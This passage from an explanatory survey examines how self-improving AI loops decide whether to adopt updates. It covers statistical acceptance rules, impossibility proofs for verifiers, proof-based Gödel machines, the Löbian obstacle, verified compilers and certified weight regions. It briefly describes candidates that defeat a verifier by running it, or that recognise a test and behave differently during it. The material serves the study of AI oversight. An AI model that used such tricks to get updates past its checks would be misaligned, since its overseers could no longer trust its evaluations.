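| Self-Harness | The score must rise on at least one of two task sets and fall on neither |
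| HarnessX | The system checks for failures on tasks it solved before |
| *GRASP* | Fixes must outnumber new failures on a mix of failed and solved tasks, with a cap on new failures |
| MOSS | The update must pass tests on failures from real use, and a user must approve it; failed health checks bring back the old version |
| AHE | The system records which fixes and new failures it expects, then checks them and rolls back if necessary |

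The simplest rule is to keep an update whenever the score rises, and *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes this rule as almost universal. It often accepts updates that scored higher only by luck. *Masked Erosion* (2026) calculates that it accepts an exact copy of the current system almost half the time if tied scores are rare. A rule similar to Self-Harness's accepts the copy at most a third of the time, but this calculation leaves out Self-Harness's repeated runs of noisy tests.

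ZayxShawn tested the simplest rule on small Qwen2.5 models. In each round, a separate language model proposed one edit to the prompt, and the loop scored the edited prompt on the same 40 test problems. When the starting prompt contained one harmful instruction to remove, 30 to 42% of the adopted changes brought no improvement on separate problems. When no real gain was available, the loop still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run. Of these, 72 to 100% were false improvements, and one model lost 4.9 points.

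ZayxShawn's alternative compares the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores ties. It works like a bet that starts with one unit. Each problem that only the new version solves multiplies the stake by 1.5, and each that only the old version solves halves it. The loop adopts the update if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one loss. If the update is no better, the chance of reaching 20 is at most 5%, however long the test lasts. That limit applies to each candidate separately, so 100 useless candidates could produce up to five false adoptions on average.

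These settings also miss modest improvements. The stake tends to shrink unless the new version wins more than 63% of the problems where the two versions' results differ. The agent in the rooms won only 57% of such problems, so this test would usually reject its edit. With a smaller bet suited to that win rate, the test would typically need about 1,300 pairs of attempts to confirm the gain.

A rule against new failures protects solved tasks more directly, but a strict version rejects many harmless updates. If an agent has a 97% chance of passing each of 50 solved tasks on any attempt, it would pass all 50 only 22% of the time, even if unchanged. And even if an updated agent passes all 50, its true rate of new failures could still be almost 6%.

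The mix of tasks in the test also matters. Suppose a test contains 20 tasks the agent previously failed and 20 it solved, and an update fixes five and breaks three. The agent gains two tasks on the test. But if it normally fails only 20% of its tasks, the same rates imply an overall change of 0.2 × 25% − 0.8 × 15%, a loss of 7 percentage points. GRASP's cap on new failures can prevent this if it is low enough. With a cap of one, an update that fixes five tasks gains at least 1 point.

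*SAGE* (2026) combines the two approaches. It compares the versions task by task, gives extra weight to new failures and adopts an edit only if its wins are statistically reliable. With the model DeepSeek-V4, the rate of regressions fell from 36.5% to zero on LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, and from 42.8% to zero on OfficeQA. Its final score was the highest in all 20 settings its developers tested, so the stricter rule did not reduce performance in those tests.

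Human reviewers may catch problems that task scores miss, such as an edit that removes a permission check no test covers. But they can't tell from the code that an edit will lower the success rate from 90% to 88%, and a health check that only detects crashes will miss this too. Detecting that fall reliably by comparing success rates takes about 3,800 tasks with each version, and users may have relied on the worse version during that time. Going back to the old version restores the scaffold, but it doesn't recall emails the agent has already sent.

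## What proofs and automated checks can guarantee

A statistical adoption rule limits how often a loop accepts a bad update, but it always leaves some chance of error. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if candidates can be arbitrary programs, no automatic verifier can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

### A candidate that runs its own verifier

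The proof treats a system as a program and uses a simple measure of true performance. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually stops and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. The current program prints 0, so a candidate is an improvement exactly when it scores 1. The verifier reads the code of both programs and must always finish with a decision.

Suppose the candidate follows these steps:

1. Run the verifier on the current program and on the candidate's own code.
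2. If the verifier accepts, print 0.
3. If the verifier rejects, print 1.

The verifier makes a mistake whether it accepts or rejects this candidate. If it accepts, the candidate prints 0 and is no better than the current program. If it rejects, the candidate prints 1 and is a real improvement. The candidate must be able to use its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists.

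The argument needs four assumptions:

- The verifier is a program that always finishes.
- True performance depends only on what a system does, not on how its code is written.
- At least one possible behaviour is better than another.
- Candidates may run any computation, including the verifier itself, for as long as it takes.

Most measures that builders care about, such as average reward or the success rate on a set of tasks, satisfy the second and third assumptions. The theorem doesn't cover a verifier that asks a person, because a person is not a program that always finishes, but the person may still decide badly.

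The result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953. Rice showed that if some programs behave in a given way and others do not, no program can correctly sort all programs into those two groups. Scoring higher than the current system is such a behaviour, so Rice's theorem already rules out a perfect verifier. Moser and colleagues acknowledge this and claim no new proof technique. They add an explicit candidate on which the verifier fails and extend the result to search.

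The extension matters because a loop only has to find one improvement when the proposer offers any, not judge every candidate correctly. Suppose the first program on the proposer's list runs the search procedure, then prints 0 if the search picks that program and 1 if it does not. Every other program on the list is a copy of the current system. If the search picks the first program, it gets one that prints 0, and if it picks a copy or nothing, it misses the only improvement on the list, because the first program then prints 1. The search fails even if it can read the proposer's code.

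### Random and secret verifiers

Flipping coins doesn't let a verifier get around the theorem, even though a candidate can't predict the flips. Suppose a random verifier always finishes and judges every candidate correctly with a probability of at least two thirds. Because it always finishes, it can flip only a limited number of coins for each candidate. An ordinary program could then work through every possible sequence of flips and calculate the exact probability of acceptance. With three flips, for example, there are eight sequences, and if six of them lead to acceptance, the probability is 75%. A program that accepted whenever the probability was at least one half would always be right. The theorem rules out such a program, so the random verifier can't exist either.

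Keeping the verifier secret doesn't restore the guarantee, because the candidate that defeats the verifier exists whether or not anyone can write it. Secrecy can make that candidate harder to find. But if the proposer receives the verifier's comments or learns which candidates it accepted, the proposer can learn to predict the verifier's decisions and use those predictions in place of the verifier. Preventing this would require withholding that feedback, and most self-improvement loops rely on feedback.

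A verifier that changes over time has the same problem. For each state it can be in, some candidate defeats it in that state.

### What time limits restore

Real loops test only a limited number of candidates and stop each test after a set time. Moser and colleagues prove that these limits make a perfect search possible if the proposer also has a time limit. The search runs each candidate for at most *T* steps. If the current system does not print 1 in that time, the search picks the first candidate that does. It never picks a candidate that fails this test, and it finds one that passes if any exists.

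The candidate that runs its own verifier is no longer a problem. The search has to run the candidate for up to *T* steps, so the search takes longer than *T* steps. A candidate that waits for the search to finish before printing anything runs out of time and scores 0.

The guarantee covers only the *bounded score*, the score within the time limit. A program that would print 1 a step after the limit counts as a failure. For agents that act in an environment, an exact guarantee also requires a limited number of steps, a finite set of possible actions and observations, and probabilities and rewards that a program can calculate as exact fractions. A simulator can meet these conditions, but nobody knows the exact probabilities of what real users will do.

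### A rising score and falling performance

A self-improvement loop can lower a system's true score even if the verifier never makes a mistake about the bounded score. In an example by Moser and colleagues, the true score is the number of tasks that a system eventually solves, and the bounded score is the number it solves within the time limit. The starting system solves all ten tasks but takes too long on each. Every update makes the system fast enough on one more task but unable to solve another, so the bounded score rises by one while the true score falls by one.

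| Version | Solved in time (bounded score) | Solved too late | Never solved | Solved in total (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The verifier accepts all five updates because each one raises the bounded score. No candidate runs the verifier or tries to deceive anyone. The verifier can't distinguish a slow solution from no solution, so it doesn't detect the loss.

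An occasional evaluation with a longer time limit exposes the decline only if the team also tests the starting system. Version 5 scores 5 with either limit, so testing it alone would reveal nothing wrong. Version 0 scores 10 with the longer limit, which shows that half the solutions have been lost by version 5. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast this kind of drift could grow if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

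The decline does not matter if users also need answers within the time limit, because the late solutions were useless to them and the loop did improve the system.

### How much the worst case matters

A critic can object that these theorems concern contrived programs. An ordinary code edit looks nothing like a program that runs its own verifier and does the opposite. Engineers also routinely prove that particular programs will stop, even though no program can determine for every other program whether it will. Moser and colleagues agree that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement or useful verifiers for restricted kinds of update.

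The objection is right about typical candidates, but a loop keeps the candidates with the highest scores, so a rare exploit can win a wide search. A candidate can also cause a similar failure without running the verifier, by recognising a test and behaving differently during it. The theorems show that, without some limit on what candidates may do, a verifier that never accepts a bad candidate must also fail to accept some real improvements. They do not show how often a loop will produce a bad candidate that its verifier accepts, so builders have to measure that.

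In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws the much stronger conclusion that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified to stay safe. His central theorem, which applies Rice's theorem, correctly implies that no single procedure can determine for every system whether an update will preserve safety. This does not rule out determining it for a particular system that keeps changing.

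Suppose a program calculates drug doses and changes its formula every night. Its last instruction caps the dose at 10 mg, and no update can alter that instruction. The program's behaviour may never stop changing, but a short proof shows that no version will give more than 10 mg. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the allowed changes can take a system outside his theorem.

Two of his other arguments also prove less than he claims. He argues that any adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general AI, but a simple proof checker can check a proof about a far more complex program. His result on practical verifiers relies on systems that behave well on a limited set of tested inputs and badly elsewhere, so it does not apply to a verifier that reads the code. He concedes that whether a real system ever fails this way is an empirical question. The preprint therefore adds little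 to Rice's theorem for someone judging a particular loop.

### Updates that come with a proof

A verifier can avoid bad updates completely if it is allowed to miss good ones. Rejecting everything would achieve this, but a more useful approach is to require a proof with each update. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a system that works this way. It starts with three parts:

- a program that acts in the world, which may be far from optimal;
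- a set of axioms that describe the hardware, the system's own code, what it can assume about its environment, and the reward it should maximise;
- a program that searches for pairs consisting of a rewrite and a proof.

The machine adopts a rewrite only after proving that doing so is better than keeping its current code and having the option to search for a better rewrite later. It therefore won't accept a small gain now if waiting for a larger one has a higher expected reward.

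Schmidhuber acknowledges that such a machine must ignore some real improvements. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of those statements may be about useful rewrites. A machine with limited time and memory will also miss proofs that take too long to find.

Moser and colleagues show that with their simple score, any correct proof-based verifier misses infinitely many improvements. To prove that a candidate is better, the verifier needs a proof that the current program scores 0, which can mean proving that it runs forever. A program can list every provable improvement by going through all possible proofs, but no program can list every real one, so the verifier must miss some. It must miss infinitely many, because a programmer could add any finite number of missing improvements to the list.

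A loop that requires proofs can therefore settle well below the best system it could reach, or never leave the starting system. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either when no proof exists. But engineers often adopt unproven changes because they worked in tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named after Schmidhuber's design, uses tests instead of proofs.

Proofs also depend on their axioms. Suppose one axiom is that no user will send a message longer than 1,000 words. The machine could correctly prove that a rewrite is useful under that assumption, then fail when someone sends 2,000 words.

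### Trusting a successor

An agent that relies on proofs faces a further difficulty when it builds a successor that reasons the same way, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. Suppose an agent takes an action only if its axioms prove the action is safe, and it wants its successor to follow the same rule. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance because it doesn't know what situations the successor will face, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever these axioms prove is true.

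Löb's theorem prevents this. For axioms strong enough for arithmetic, it states that

if the axioms prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", they also prove *P*.

An agent that could prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" for every *P* could prove every *P*, including false ones such as "1 = 2", so its proofs of safety would be worthless. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls the resulting inability to trust a successor the *Löbian obstacle*. "Tiling" refers to agents that build similar agents in a repeating pattern.

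The agent can get around the obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms that its own axioms can prove reliable. That successor must give its own successor even weaker axioms. If the first agent has ten extra layers of axioms and each generation loses one, this method works for only ten generations.

Another option is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties from one generation to the next. This early theoretical work does not yet give builders a test they could run on a language model.

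Builders can also avoid requiring the agent to trust its successor's reasoning. They choose one set of axioms and one proof checker at the start, and require every new version to pass a check against the same specification. No version then needs to prove that the axioms are reliable, but the builders have to accept them from outside the system, and the loop must never replace the checker.

### Verified compilers

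Compilers are a practical place to study this approach. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions that a processor can run, and many compilers translate their own code. A *verified compiler* has a machine-checked proof that every translated program gives the same outputs as the original. If the compiler can translate itself, the proof also applies to its own code, so the translated compiler behaves like the original, and so does every later version produced this way.

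Recompiling a compiler from the same source code quickly reaches a fixed point. An old compiler builds the first new version, which builds a second. If the compiler always translates the same code in the same way, the second version then builds an exact copy of itself. Further improvement requires new code, such as a better method for finding fast translations, and the changed compiler needs a new proof.

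Language models can now write both a program and a proof that it is correct. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler for which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all the code and correctness proofs. Both are in Lean, whose proof checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it. The builders therefore don't have to trust the model's reasoning, but they still have to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they want.

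A proof guarantees only what its specification states. For example, a secure program compares every letter of a password, even after a mismatch, so that the comparison always takes the same time. A compiler might make the program faster by stopping at the first mismatch. The outputs stay the same, so a proof about outputs still holds, but an attacker can time the comparison and guess the password one letter at a time. For eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 208 guesses instead of 209 billion.

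The builders could add timing to the specification, but the proof would still not cover side effects they had not thought of. Compilers are also easier to verify than chatbots, because "the same outputs" is easy to define, whereas nobody has a comparable definition of a helpful chatbot.

### Certified regions of weights

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) certifies a whole region of a neural network's weights in advance instead of proving something about each update. The method starts with a model that meets a stated requirement, such as 90% accuracy on an old task, and calculates a region around its weights in which every model meets that requirement. If training moves the weights outside this region, the method moves them back to the nearest point inside it. The guarantee holds whatever data or training method produced the update.

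The certified region may be too small to be useful. At the extreme, it contains only the current model, and the loop can't change the model at all. Each further requirement has its own region, and the model has to stay inside all of them. In experiments on image recognition and hate-speech classification, among other tasks, the method preserved old skills at least as well as methods without a guarantee. *SafeAdapt* (2026) extends the approach to reinforcement learning and notes that a common way of calculating the limits becomes less precise in deeper networks, which makes the certified region smaller.

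The requirement also usually concerns average performance, which builders can only estimate from a sample. With 1,000 fresh examples, a standard 95% confidence upper bound on the true error rate is almost 4 percentage points above the measured rate.

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, applies a simpler version to self-improvement. Let *m* be the system's safety margin, such as the distance that a robot keeps from obstacles. Let *L* be a limit on how much the robot's path can change when the weights move by one unit. Every system within a distance

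*r* = *m*/*L*

of the current weights is then safe, so the verifier only has to measure a distance. For a controller with 240 weights that steered a simulated robot, *m* was 0.326 and *L* was 44.6, which gave *r* = 0.0073. The verifier accepted 500 random changes, and none was unsafe. Each check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 for a simulation.

Scrivens contrasts this with 18 classifiers trained to recognise unsafe changes, all of which made mistakes. According to his theory, classifiers do poorly over many rounds because, when safe and unsafe changes partly look alike, a classifier can accept fewer unsafe changes only by accepting fewer safe ones. For example, if the two groups follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart, even the best classifier can accept only about 3% of safe changes while limiting the expected number of wrong acceptances to one over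 500 rounds.

However, the experiments do not compare the two approaches on equal terms. The random changes in the distance test were about 30 times smaller than those in the main classifier tests. The distance check rejected every change at the larger size but accepted every change at the smaller one, where a loop without any verifier would have done just as well.

In that test, *L* was also an estimate with a safety factor, not a proved limit. When Scrivens used proved limits, the radius fell from 0.0090 for a controller with 84 weights to 0.00003 for one with 17,408. A loop with such a small radius settles almost where it started, unless someone tests the system again and draws a new region around it.

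Repeating this process can take a system much further. In a simulated reaching task, moving through ten successive regions raised the average reward by 4.31 points. When Scrivens added obstacles, the safety margin in one representative run shrank from 0.046 to 0.001. Another of the five runs accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. Correct margins and limits would have prevented this, so at least one estimate must have been wrong.

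The largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model, for 200 steps. The verifier accepted a step without further testing if it stayed within the current region. Otherwise, the team tested the model on harmful prompts. The first run used 10 prompts and had "zero detected safety violations". The second used 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack.

| | 10 prompts | 50 prompts |
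|---|---|---|
| Steps accepted without a safety test | 158 | 151 |
| Steps tested | 42 | 49 |
| Tests failed | 0 | 20 |
| Final model judged safe | Yes | No |

The zero in the first run comes from only 42 tests of 10 prompts each. A model that responds unsafely to 5% of harmful prompts would pass a test of 10 independent prompts 60% of the time. In the second run, the final model scored 0.98 out of 1 on the safety test, so either the distance check accepted an unsafe step or the loop kept a model that had failed its test.

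The calculation of the region is doubtful too. The safety margin appears to be the share of prompts that the model handles safely. That share jumps whenever one answer changes from safe to unsafe, however small the change in the weights, so no finite *L* can limit how fast it changes. Scrivens treats skipping 7,550 prompt evaluations in the second run as a saving, but running them on the 151 untested steps would have shown how many of those steps were unsafe.
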